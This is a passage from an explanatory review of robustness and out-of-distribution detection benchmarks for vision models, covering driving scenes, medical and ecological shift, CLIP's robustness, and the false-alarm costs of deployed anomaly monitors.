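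A detector that scores well on one set of roads may do poorly on another. The ISSU benchmark, from *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (2025), has its own training images, so researchers can compare detectors trained on them with detectors trained on Cityscapes. Delić and colleagues report results for UNO, the leader on RoadAnomaly21, on ISSU's still images of anomalies. To catch 95% of the anomalous pixels, UNO wrongly flagged 3.0% of the normal pixels when trained on ISSU and 92.9% when trained on Cityscapes. SAFe's false positive rate hardly changed, at 17.7% with ISSU training and 16.9% with Cityscapes training, but its average precision fell from 58.8% to 32.1%.

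### Bad weather and unknown objects in one test

A car in fog has to label familiar things correctly as well as find unfamiliar ones. The BRAVO challenge scores both abilities, on real and altered street scenes. Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024), in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*, describe six sets of images:

- real scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness
- real scenes with unknown objects, from SegmentMeIfYouCan
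- 500 scenes with artificial raindrops on the lens
- 308 scenes with artificial light flares
- 656 scenes into which software had painted unknown objects of 26 kinds
- 329 scenes with random backgrounds in place of the road and sidewalk

The BRAVO Index is the harmonic mean of two scores, 2ab/(a + b), so it is low if either score is low. The semantic score combines label accuracy with measures of confidence, including calibration. The out-of-distribution (OOD) score measures how well low confidence identifies unknown objects. One entry with scores of 66.3 and 22.5 had an index of 33.6, compared with an ordinary average of 44.4.

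The winner, based on DINOv2, had an index of 77.9, which combined a semantic score of 69.8 and an OOD score of 88.1. The next best team reached 62.6. Across all submissions, the two scores had a correlation of −0.05, so a submission's score on one task did not predict its score on the other. Teams that trained on several datasets did no better than teams that used only Cityscapes.

These abilities don't always go together. One variant of the winning entry, which used a more elaborate final stage called Mask2Former, had the most accurate labels and the best detection of unknown objects among the variants. But its confidence didn't reliably indicate when it had mislabelled familiar things, and its index was only 64.5. A monitor built on that confidence would catch the sofa in the road but often miss a mislabelled cyclist. UNCV's *BRAVO Challenge* (2025) kept the same images and added a track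 for models trained only on synthetic scenes.

### Hazards on dashcam video

The benchmarks so far use individual images, and the unknown objects in them are not necessarily dangerous. *COOOL* ("Challenge Of Out-Of-Label"; AlShami, Kalita and colleagues, 2024) contains over 200 dashcam videos of drivers reacting to hazards, including kangaroos, wild boars, plastic bags and smoke as well as ordinary cars and pedestrians. A system has to determine when the driver starts to react, which object is the hazard and what that object is. Its score is its mean accuracy on the three tasks.

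In the benchmark by AlShami and colleagues, most frames contain one to five potential hazards, but some contain up to 26. More than 10,000 of the marked objects are smaller than 50 by 50 pixels. To discourage guessing, the score is the number of correctly chosen hazards divided by the number of real hazards or the number of guesses, whichever is larger. If a frame has one hazard, a model that makes three guesses scores at most one third.

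*Zero-shot Hazard Identification in Autonomous Driving* (Picek, Čermák and Hanzl, 2024) describes the competition entry that came second among 32 teams. It looked for sudden changes in pixel speed and in the size of the marked objects, which can accompany braking. It chose the hazard by combining closeness to the centre of the picture with a classifier that treated anything outside a list of normal traffic as suspicious. A model trained on images and text then described the object.

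The entry cut the baseline's error by 33%. If the baseline had scored 40%, the entry would have scored about 60%. But the baseline was very simple and always chose the object nearest the centre of the picture.

COOOL is also easier than driving. The organisers supplied a box around every candidate object, so the teams only had to pick the hazards from a list. Every video also contains at least one hazard, so the test can't measure how often a system would brake needlessly on a road without hazards. Picek and colleagues had no labelled videos for development and used the public leaderboard to compare their ideas, which may have inflated their score a little. *2COOOL* (2025) describes a follow-up workshop on the same problem.

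### Objects that get no box

Many driving systems use object detection, in which a network draws a box around each object and labels it. The network may label a sofa in the road "car" or draw no box around it. Ordinary training encourages the second failure, because the network learns to treat unlabelled objects in training photographs as background. Unfamiliarity scores computed for each box can't catch this second failure, because the sofa has no box to score.

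Benchmarks for detecting unknown objects have labelling faults similar to those in the ImageNet test sets. Chan and colleagues found that the original Lost & Found data counted children and bicycles as anomalies, although Cityscapes contains both. Removing these images and some with invalid labels cut the test set from 1,864 objects to 1,709. They also found labelling mistakes in BDD-Anomaly, another driving benchmark, which has only three kinds of anomalous object.

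### Failed cameras and bad weather

Driving has its own versions of ImageNet-C, which include equipment failures. *RoboBEV*, by Xie, Kong and colleagues (2023), tests systems that combine pictures from six cameras into a map of the objects around a car. It applies eight kinds of damage, including fog, snow, darkness, failed cameras and missing frames. The overall score of one detector, DETR3D, fell from 42.2% on clean images to 39.1% in simulated fog, 28.6% with failed cameras, 26.0% with missing frames and 19.1% in simulated snow. *Robo3D* (2023) applies the same idea to lidar, with damage such as wet ground and missing laser beams.

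Losing a camera differs from blurring its picture because an object visible only to that camera is missing from the current images, so a more robust classifier can't recover it. The system has to detect the failure and slow down, or rely on another sensor or earlier frames.

In real photographs, too, some hazards reduce performance much more than others. WildDash, a benchmark of difficult road scenes, reports how much each visual hazard lowers a network's quality score. The first network on its leaderboard loses 39% to windscreen interference, 24% to underexposure and 22% to particles in the air, but nothing to lens distortion. The second has almost the same overall score but loses 42% to particles. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026), the report of a robot perception competition, finds that even leading methods still often perform worse in unseen conditions.

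### New hospitals and new camera sites

In medicine and ecology, distribution shift often comes from using a model in a new place. *WILDS*, by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), collects datasets whose training and test data come from different real sources, such as hospitals, cameras or regions.

The Camelyon17 test consists of about 450,000 small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the network must decide whether the centre of each image contains a tumour. Networks train on images from three hospitals. Researchers use the fourth hospital's images to choose settings and the fifth's for the final test. Standard training gave an accuracy of 93.2% on new images from the training hospitals but only 70.3% at the fifth hospital, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy at the fifth hospital also varied a lot between training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

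iWildCam has about 203,000 photographs from 323 camera traps, which take a picture when an animal passes. The network chooses among 182 labels and is tested on photographs from cameras that supplied no training images. A camera trap stays in one place, so a network can learn to associate a species with a particular tree or slope. The main score, macro F1, counts rare species as much as common ones. It fell from 47.0% on cameras used in training to 31.0% on new ones.

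These benchmarks test covariate shift. For out-of-distribution detection, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) built *OpenMIBOOD* from 14 medical datasets covering tissue slides, endoscopy and brain scans. They tested 24 detectors and found that results from ordinary photographs did not carry over to medical images, so a hospital can't choose a detector from the OpenOOD rankings alone.

### Plankton and bubbles

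Automatic underwater cameras photograph plankton and much else. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, Han, He and colleagues (2025) used images from Daya Bay in China, where jellyfish can clog a power plant's cooling systems. They trained networks on 54 kinds of plankton and tested 22 detectors on 26 other kinds, on 12 kinds of clutter such as bubbles and body fragments, and on unrelated pictures such as digits and house numbers.

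The table gives results for ViM, the best detector overall, which combines a score from the features with one from the logits. The last two columns give the share of unfamiliar images ViM accepted while accepting 95% or 99% of the familiar plankton.

| Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Accepted at 95% | Accepted at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other plankton | 96.3% | 23.1% | 64.3% |
| Bubbles and particles | 97.6% | 13.8% | 45.6% |
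| Unrelated pictures | 99.97% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

As in the sorting machine test, unrelated pictures were very easy to reject, and the images the camera would really meet were much harder. Clutter is also far more common than the plankton of interest. Suppose 1,000 images contain 100 familiar plankton and 900 bubbles and particles. At the 95% setting, ViM would accept 95 of the plankton and about 124 of the bubbles and particles, so most of the accepted images would be clutter despite an AUROC of almost 98%.

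Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because Han and colleagues report each detector with the network that gave it the best test results. For ViM, they used one network for other plankton and a different one for clutter.

### Defects on a production line

In industrial inspection, an "anomaly" is usually a product defect, such as a crack or a missing wire. *RobustMAD* (Arunan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models that answer written questions about photographs of products. It focuses on models with about four billion parameters, which are small enough to run inside a factory. The benchmark has 410 images of 20 kinds of object, with 4,510 multiple-choice and 7,380 open-ended questions.

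Some questions show a perfect example of the product beside the one to inspect. Others have no valid answer, for example because they refer to a part that isn't in the picture. The researchers repeated all the questions with motion blur added to half the images and low light to the other half. The table gives accuracy on the multiple-choice questions and, in the last column, the average mark out of 5 for open-ended answers.

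| Model | All | Defects, one image | Defects, with perfect example | No valid answer | All, blurred or dark | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.3% | 76.6% | 84.9% | 86.0% | 86.1% | 3.12 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.3% | 74.2% | 79.6% | 76.3% | 79.6% | 2.73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.8% | 86.1% | 86.8% | 97.1% | 93.0% | 3.71 |

Blur and darkness lowered these models' scores by less than three points overall. The subject of the photograph had a larger effect. On single images, Qwen3-VL-4B answered 80.3% of the defect questions correctly for everyday objects but 61.3% for cables, transistors and circuit boards, which require technical knowledge.

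The wording of a question could also change a model's answer. One model correctly identified frayed copper wires when asked whether a cable had any defects, but described everything as intact when asked to confirm that the same cable had no major defects. The image was the same both times, so a detector of unfamiliar images would have had no basis for flagging the error.

GPT-5 helped write the questions and then marked the open-ended answers. Human experts checked all the questions, and other experts agreed with 93.8% of the marks in a sample, so the marks seem fairly reliable.

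### The benchmarks compared

The table lists the best result reported above for each benchmark, or a baseline where marked. The benchmarks use different metrics, so the scores do not show which setting is hardest.

| Benchmark | Setting | Kind of anomaly | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | Streets | Small unknown objects | Pixel AP | 89.1% (public images) |
| RoadAnomaly21 | Streets | Unknown objects anywhere | Pixel AP; object F1 | 96.3%; 48.7% |
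| RoadObstacle21 | Road ahead | Any obstacle | Pixel AP | 95.5% |
| OoDIS | Road ahead | Separate unknown objects | Object AP | 41.7% |
| BRAVO | Streets | Weather, flare, unknown objects | BRAVO Index | 77.9 |
| COOOL | Dashcam video | Unusual hazards | Mean accuracy | 33% less error than baseline (second place) |
| RoboBEV | Six car cameras | Weather, camera failure | Detection score | 19.1% in snow, 28.6% with failed cameras (baseline) |
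| Camelyon17 | Tissue slides | New hospital | Accuracy | 70.3% (baseline) |
| iWildCam | Camera traps | New camera site | Macro F1 | 31.0% (baseline) |
| Daya Bay plankton | Underwater camera | Other plankton | AUROC | 96.3% |
| RobustMAD | Factory inspection | Defects, blur, low light | Multiple-choice accuracy | 93.8%; 93.0% when blurred or dark |

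## Have large pretrained models solved the problem?

Networks pretrained on very large image collections have produced several of the best results so far, including DINOv3's score on ImageNet-C and the DINOv2 entry that won the BRAVO challenge. Pretraining at this scale has removed many of the failures that older networks showed on sketches, noise and blur. But much of the gain seems to come from having similar images in the training data, so it may not extend to images that are rare even on the web.

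### How CLIP matches images with text

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for text. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned images from the web, so that the list for an image is more similar to the list for its own caption than to the lists for other captions.

To classify a picture, the user writes a sentence for each label, such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP computes the cosine similarity sᵢ between the image's list and each sentence's list, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities:

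pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ).

With τ = 0.01, similarities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.22 for dog, cat and horse give "dog" a probability of 99.3%. This method is called zero-shot classification because it requires no training images for the task, so adding the label "fox" only takes another sentence.

CLIP was much less sensitive to shifts than earlier models. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet-trained networks lose about 12 percentage points between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, while CLIP models lose about six. The difference was larger for sketches. One of the smaller CLIP models scored 63.4% on ImageNet and 42.3% on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches of the same objects. An ImageNet-trained network with a slightly higher ImageNet score, 68%, would be expected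 to score only about 14% on the sketches.

### Broad training data or familiar test images?

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, so Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, the kinds of images, captions in training, sentences as labels, and the training loss. To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained one network on the photographs with this text and another on the same photographs with class labels.

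The captions made almost no difference to effective robustness, the accuracy on shifted images beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts. The caption-trained model scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on the sketches. Earlier work had ruled out the number of training images as the cause, because adding images improves accuracy on shifted images only as much as ordinary accuracy predicts. Fang and colleagues concluded that the main cause of CLIP's effective robustness was the greater diversity of its training images. Captions helped indirectly, because they let OpenAI use varied images from the web without paying people to label them.

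That leaves open why diverse data helps. The model might learn more general features, or the web might contain pictures like those in the tests. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) found that LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches that had duplicates, but only 35% of those without similar counterparts.

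They then removed the 8.3 million training images, out of about 201 million, that were closer to a test sketch than anything in ImageNet's training set was. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, still far above the 14% expected of an ImageNet-trained network. Similar pruning for ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet hardly changed the scores. The 2023 paper concluded that close matches explained little of CLIP's robustness.

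A year later, some of the same researchers challenged that conclusion. Removing a sketch of a dog that resembles a test image leaves thousands of other sketches in the training set, from which a model can still learn what sketches look like. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that at least 6.4% of the pruned collection still consisted of renditions, such as sketches and paintings. The researchers labelled 19,000 web images by hand, trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions, and used the classifiers to select 57 million images that were almost all photographs. The table shows the average accuracy of CLIP models trained on three sets of this size and tested on sets cleaned in the same way.

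| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Ordinary web sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when they were left out of its training data. The relative loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so collecting more photographs would probably not close the gap. Even 57 million images is a small training set by current standards, though, and all the models had the same fairly small architecture.

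The photographs-only model kept its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, so training on varied photographs seems to help with unusual photographs. For drawings, most of the benefit came from drawings in the training data. Even a small number helped a lot, and models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given score. An engineer who knows that a camera will be used in fog can therefore expect to gain from adding some foggy images to the training data, but this doesn't help with conditions that nobody thought to include.

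### What counts as unfamiliar to a model trained on the web

These results also make it hard to say what "out-of-distribution" means for a large model. ImageNet's training set is public and has 1,000 labels, so a researcher can check whether it contains foxes or fog. Companies often keep the training data of large models secret, and even a public collection of 400 million pictures is too large for anyone to inspect by hand. ImageNet-R was clearly a shifted test for a network trained on ImageNet photographs, but for CLIP it partly tests kinds of picture that were in the training data.

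An image outside the task's labels may still be familiar to a large pretrained model. CLIP, for example, has almost certainly trained on pictures of foxes, even if a user supplies only the labels dog, cat and horse. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *OODBench* that a definition based on unseen categories doesn't work for vision-language models (VLMs), which have no fixed list of categories. Anyone testing such a model therefore has to state whether the test images are rare in the training data, outside the labels for the task, or just difficult.

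### Distortions that are rare on the web

For LAION-C, Li and colleagues chose the first of these options and looked for distortions that a web-trained model would hardly ever have encountered. They had easily found pictures in LAION resembling ImageNet-C's noise, blur and weather. Their six replacements are deliberately artificial:

- Mosaic rebuilds the picture from small photographs of matching colour.
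- Vertical lines redraws it as short, bent strokes.
- Glitched shifts blocks of the picture sideways and misaligns its colours.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.
- Geometric shapes covers it with circles, stars and squares.
- Stickers covers it with patches cut from other photographs.

Each distortion has five levels. The task is to choose among 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, so guessing would score about 6%.

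Nineteen students took the same test in a darkened laboratory. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, had two seconds to click on a category, and earned a bonus for high scores. Each student worked on only two of the distortions, so the overall score for the best person combines results from several students. In the table, "best model" is the highest score in each row among 16 image classifiers and two chatbots, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

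| Distortion | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Vertical lines | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Glitched | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
| Overall | 67.5% | 55.2% | 47.0% |

EVA, a large vision transformer, scored highest overall. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, both above the average person, while a ResNet-50 scored 19.9%. This is good evidence that the large models' robustness extends beyond the distortions in their training data. They also have room to improve. Training one model on the test distortions raised its accuracy on mosaics from 45.2% to 80.6%, so the pictures must still contain enough information to identify many of the objects.

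The models seem to get their answers differently from people. Models and people scored between 0.15 and 0.45 on a scale where 1 means two observers fail on exactly the same pictures and 0 means they agree no more than chance. At the highest level, where stickers hide about 92% of the object, Li and colleagues suspect that the models use the visible background. That works if boats are usually on water, but it is a shortcut, like recognising horses by the grass around them. People also can't reliably predict by looking at a picture whether one of these models will fail on it.

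### Detecting an unfamiliar object by naming it

CLIP also offers a way to detect unfamiliar objects without training a detector. Maximum concept matching applies the softmax confidence score to CLIP's probabilities pᵢ and flags an image if the best match is weak:

S(x) = 1 − maxᵢ pᵢ.

Suppose a photograph of a fox has similarities of 0.24, 0.22 and 0.20 to the labels "dog", "cat" and "horse". With a softmax temperature of τ = 0.01, "dog" gets a probability of 86.7%, compared with 99.3% for the real dog. A threshold between the two would flag the fox, but the margin is small because the softmax compares only the known labels.

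Negative labels address this by giving the image other names to match. The detector adds a long list of words outside the known categories, and the score becomes the share of the softmax that goes to those words:

S(x) = Σ_negative exp(sⱼ/τ) / (Σ_known exp(sᵢ/τ) + Σ_negative exp(sⱼ/τ)).

If the list of negative words includes "fox" and the photograph's similarity to it is 0.31, "fox" receives 99.9% of the total and the detector flags the image. If the only negative word is "gravel", with a similarity of 0.15, "gravel" receives about 0.01% and the detector accepts the fox as a known animal.

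The method is convenient because an operator can change the known labels by editing a list. It works well when the unfamiliar images are very different from the familiar ones, but NegLabel, the negative-label method that Noda and colleagues tested, did poorly on the related breeds in ImageNet-X. One likely reason is that NegLabel picks words far in meaning from the known labels. This avoids rejecting known objects, but it also tends to leave out the names of the objects most similar to them.

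### Harder tests of multimodal models

Three studies from 2026 tested whether models that answer questions about images can handle difficult scenes. The studies used very different methods to choose their images, which affects what the scores mean.

Lin and colleagues took ordinary photographs and street scenes whose objects people had already marked. They used the models CLIP and BLIP-2 to measure how well each object's name matched the whole picture. A model flagged an object if its match score was below 0.05 or another label matched better. Objects flagged by one model went into a simple set and those flagged by both into a hard set, giving about 40,000 yes-or-no questions. Each object had two questions, whether the picture contained it and whether it did not, so a model that always answered yes would score 50%.

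The study tested ten models, mostly from 2024. GPT-4o's accuracy was 92.0% on ordinary image-object pairs, 73.4% on the simple set and 65.1% on the hard set. Gemini's accuracy fell from 91.1% on ordinary pairs to 63.5% on the hard set, though the main results do not specify which version was tested. When Lin and colleagues told the models to work step by step, Gemini's accuracy on the hard set rose to 73.5%, but GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary pairs dropped to 78.1%.

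It is unclear whether these large losses are failures on unfamiliar objects. If a photograph shows a car and a bicycle, only one label can match best, so the rule flags the other object, even if it is an ordinary car or bicycle. OODBench therefore largely measures whether models notice common objects that are small, near the edge of the picture or partly hidden. That matters for driving, where a cyclist at the edge may be the main hazard, but it is a different problem from detecting something unexpected, such as a sofa in the road.

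*RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests models under conditions that a household or factory robot might meet. Its roughly 7,200 items cover 16 kinds of difficulty in four groups: materials such as glass, odd viewpoints, bad lighting, and arrangements such as piles and clutter. Some images came from existing robot datasets, some were new photographs, and others were ordinary scenes the team edited. Models had to answer multiple-choice questions or mark the position of an object.

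The best of 16 models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, scored 58.1% overall, compared with 46.2% for GPT-5.5 and 44.8% for Gemini 3.1. Scores were especially low on stacked objects, at 27.1% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 21.8% for GPT-5.5. The edited scenes give the clearest estimate of the loss in accuracy because the questions stayed the same. The Qwen3.6 models' accuracy fell from 64.3% to 40.1% after the editing. Two other model families hardly changed, but they had answered only about 10% to 12% of questions correctly before it.

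The ranking is less reliable than the losses. Wu and colleagues limited every answer to 64 tokens (short pieces of text), which may have lowered the scores of models that normally reason at length before answering. The ranking also depends on the mix of tasks. GPT-5.5 had the highest score on multiple-choice questions about spatial relations, 80.3%, but scored only 30.5% at locating a named object.

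The most recent study, *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026), generated new images and searched for the ones that caused errors. The search starts from a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly", and GPT-6 Luna proposes ten small changes to it. A filter discards captions that a second language model rates as too improbable. An image generator then draws the remaining scenes, and an object detector rejects any image in which it can't find the dragonfly. A fairly weak model tries to classify the images that are left, and the image it gets most wrong becomes the starting point for the next round. After three rounds, the dragonfly sits on a porcelain teacup, in front of a blurred pond and among tiny orbiting planets.

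Accuracy fell by about 45% on image classification and about 23% on questions about images. In one comparison, four ImageNet classifiers averaged 77.0% accuracy after the first round, 49.5% after the second and 24.0% after the third. Generated images without the unusual changes lowered accuracy by no more than 1%, so the drops were not caused simply by the images being artificial.

Some of the apparent errors may come from the test, though. When people checked 699 generated images, 79 had passed the object detector without showing the right object, which is at least 13% of those that passed. The search probably makes this worse, because it tends to select images that produce wrong answers, and a picture that should show a dragonfly but doesn't is very likely to produce one. Adding a hot-air balloon was one of the most damaging changes, but "balloon" is also an ImageNet category, so a classifier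 that answered "balloon" would have named something in the picture. As with ImageNet-A, the images were selected for difficulty, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use.

None of the three studies tested a GPT-6 model or any version of Claude. Sivakumar and colleagues tested eight models from families such as Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and InternVL on questions about images, and used GPT-6 Luna only to write captions. The newest OpenAI and Google models tested were GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1, so how far later models have closed the gap is unknown. Some conditions, such as the blur and darkness in the factory inspection test, already cause little trouble.

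### Speed, size and invented details

A car or robot has to get its answer in time, often without a connection to a data centre. Lin and colleagues report that GPT-4o took almost ten hours to answer 10,158 yes-or-no questions, or about 3.5 seconds each, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 49 metres. Qwen2-VL, with seven billion parameters, averaged 0.07 seconds per question on two data-centre graphics cards, in which the car travels one metre. These averages are only a rough guide because they depend on the network connection and on how many questions ran at once, so the delay for a single urgent question could be quite different.

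Models small enough to run on board are usually less accurate. On RoboStressBench, Qwen3.5 scored 49.8% with four billion parameters and 58.0% with 27 billion, but the largest InternVL3.5 model did worse than the smallest. Wu and colleagues also gave a small model a helper that identified what made an image difficult, such as darkness, and edited the image to reduce it. The helper raised the score from 43.2% to 49.0% but added two processing steps. An editor that brightens a dark scene may also add details the camera never recorded.

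The language models can invent details as well. When Li and colleagues collected the models' reasons for their answers on LAION-C, Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled a glitched picture of a dog "bird" and cited orange feathers and something like a wattle. GPT-4o described a chair as a metallic object with a handle, resembling a hammer. The instructions required a category for every picture, so some wrong guesses were unavoidable, but the models made up the supporting details. If a planner or a remote operator relies on such descriptions, a fluent but false one may be harder to question than a low confidence score.

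The models also miss objects that are present. GPT-4o recognised 95.7% of the objects in OODBench's ordinary pairs but only 71.0% in the hard set. The model's description would not mention a missed object, so a safety monitor that reads the description would need another source of evidence, such as radar or a separate obstacle detector.

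## Do good benchmark scores predict safe behaviour in use?

Test sets for anomaly detectors contain many unfamiliar images, but a camera in use may record one only rarely. Suppose one frame in 100,000 is anomalous, and a detector catches 95% of anomalous frames and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones. In a million frames, it would catch nine or ten anomalies and raise about 50,000 false alarms, or 1,800 an hour at ten frames a second.

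The share of alarms that are real is

tπ / (tπ + f(1 − π)),

where t is the detection rate, f the false positive rate and π the share of frames that are anomalous. In the example it is 0.019%, or about one alarm in 5,300. The detector's AUROC gives no hint of this, because it doesn't depend on how common anomalies are.

Stefan Axelsson described the same problem for network intrusion detection in 2000. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning detectors in that field still wrongly flag about one normal event in 100, and a few manage one in 1,000. For half the alarms in the example to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one frame in 105,000 without lowering the detection rate, and there would still be a false alarm about every three hours.

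### Correlated frames and averaging over time

Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so counting frames can exaggerate the number of separate false alarms. At 10 frames per second, if each false alarm comes from a shadow that stays in view for three seconds, 1,800 flagged frames an hour are only 60 episodes. The similarity between frames also makes the detection rate harder to interpret. A rate of 95% might mean that the detector misses each object in one frame out of 20, which hardly matters, or that it misses one object in 20 completely.

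A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for several flagged frames in a row. If errors in different frames were independent, requiring three would cut false alarms from 1,800 an hour to about 4.5, because the probability of three false positives in a row would be 0.05³. The real improvement is much smaller, since a shadow that causes one false positive will probably cause another a tenth of a second later. Waiting for the third frame also delays the alarm by 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about three metres.

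CUSUM, a method from 1954, adds up evidence instead of requiring an unbroken run. For an anomaly score sₜ at time t, it computes

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + sₜ − k)

and raises an alarm when C passes a limit h. Suppose k is 2, h is 5, normal frames score 1 and anomalous ones score 4. A single stray score of 6 raises C to 4, and the next normal frames bring it back down. A real anomaly adds 2 per frame and triggers the alarm on the third. Raising h reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) applied CUSUM to simulated control tasks and still found quite high false alarm rates.

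Long recordings of normal operation give a more direct estimate of how a system will behave in use. In *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, Ma, Yan and Wu (2026) tested a rule-based monitor for detecting covered lenses and sudden changes of scene. It raised no false alarms in 9.09 hours of public footage. That result is still statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 0.33 false alarms an hour, or about eight a day.

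### A threshold on a new camera

Suppose a detector's scores for normal frames from one camera average 10, with a standard deviation of 2, and a threshold of 13.3 flags 5% of them. A second camera has a slightly dirty lens, which raises all its scores by 2, so the same threshold flags 26% of its normal frames. The detector's AUROC is the same on both cameras because the scores of anomalous frames also rise by 2. The only problem is that the threshold is too low for the second camera.

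A detector that works on one camera may have no usable threshold on another. Ma and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise tampering, such as a covered or moved camera, in footage from one camera. On later days from the same camera, it caught 89.0% of the tampered frames and wrongly flagged 4.9% of the normal ones. On a second camera, it caught nothing at any threshold that kept false positives to 5%. Their rule-based monitor kept its false positive rate below 5% on both cameras, but it caught only 2% to 3% of the tampered frames, most of which showed kinds of tampering it wasn't designed to detect.

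Weather can have a similar effect on a single camera. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) notes that an object detector with a fixed confidence threshold has different rates of missed objects and false alarms in blur, noise or fog. It proposes estimating the current rates from the detector's internal signals. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews two earlier methods that tune thresholds on familiar images and then use them in different conditions, and finds that neither guarantees a miss rate in those conditions.

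Designers could tune the threshold on examples of likely problems, but they have to guess which problems will occur. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* tested 24 monitors against nine threats, including new objects, blur and deliberate attacks. Thresholds worked best when the researchers tuned them on familiar images plus examples of the threat being tested. Adding a mixture of other threats instead gave no consistent benefit over familiar images alone. A high AUROC shows that a good threshold exists, but designers may have no way to find it before the threat appears.

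The detector that works best on one set of images, or with one model, may not work best with another. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) compared seven detectors that work with vision-language models on 17 sets of familiar images. Every detector had a false positive rate above 80% on at least one set, measured at a 95% true positive rate. NegLabel, which compares an image with a list of unrelated words, beat maximum concept matching by 13.1 points on ImageNet but did 38.4 points worse on handwritten digits. Changing only the vision-language model changed the best detector in seven of 13 settings.

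De la Jara and colleagues reduced the problem by combining a detector with two other signals and flagging an image if any of the three was unusual for familiar images in the new setting. With maximum concept matching as the detector, this lowered the average false positive rate from 42.6% to 30.5%. The method needs only unlabelled familiar images, which are usually easy to collect once a camera is in place.

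### An audit of surveillance cameras

Surveillance companies promise cameras that learn what is normal and flag everything else. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (Rashidi, 2026) tested how such systems perform when trained on one scene and used on another. The audit used four public video datasets, two of pedestrian walkways and two of university campuses, with anomalies such as bicycles, carts and people running.

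For each dataset, a pretrained network turned the normal training frames into lists of features. The anomaly score of a test frame was one minus its average similarity to the five nearest training frames. Four networks, four training sets and four test sets gave 64 combinations, and in 48 of them the training and test frames came from different datasets. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Network | Same dataset | Different dataset |
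|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 70.6% | 49.5% |
| DINOv2 | 72.5% | 49.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 68.6% | 51.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 69.8% | 50.1% |
| Average | 70.4% | 49.9% |

On a different dataset, the detectors did no better than guessing. DINOv2 was the best network on familiar scenes, with an AUROC of 90.1% on one walkway, but had the largest average drop on new ones. In some combinations the AUROC fell as low as 34%, probably because the new scene's ordinary background looked more unusual than its anomalies. Replacing the nearest-neighbour score with a Mahalanobis score on three of the datasets gave almost the same results, so the scoring formula was not the main cause of the drop.

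Rashidi also set thresholds that caught 90% of the anomalous frames and counted false alarms at ten frames a second. The median was 26,406 false alarms an hour on the same dataset and 32,456 on a different one. A detector that flagged 90% of frames at random would raise 32,400. Each flagged frame counts as a separate alarm, so grouping them into episodes would give a lower number, but a monitor that flags most normal frames would still be useless.

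The audit shows that an operator can't move this kind of detector to a new camera without recalibrating it. It is less informative about a properly installed system, because surveillance cameras usually stay in one place and an operator can record normal footage from each. The same-dataset results, which were also poor, are closer to that case. But the detector was deliberately simple. It compared whole frames, in which a bicycle may be small, and ignored motion. Systems trained on video, which Rashidi did not test, might do better.

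Even a perfect detector of unusual events would not reliably identify danger, because unusual events can be harmless. A bicycle on a walkway, for example, is an anomaly in these datasets but is rarely a threat.

### Whether the measures agree

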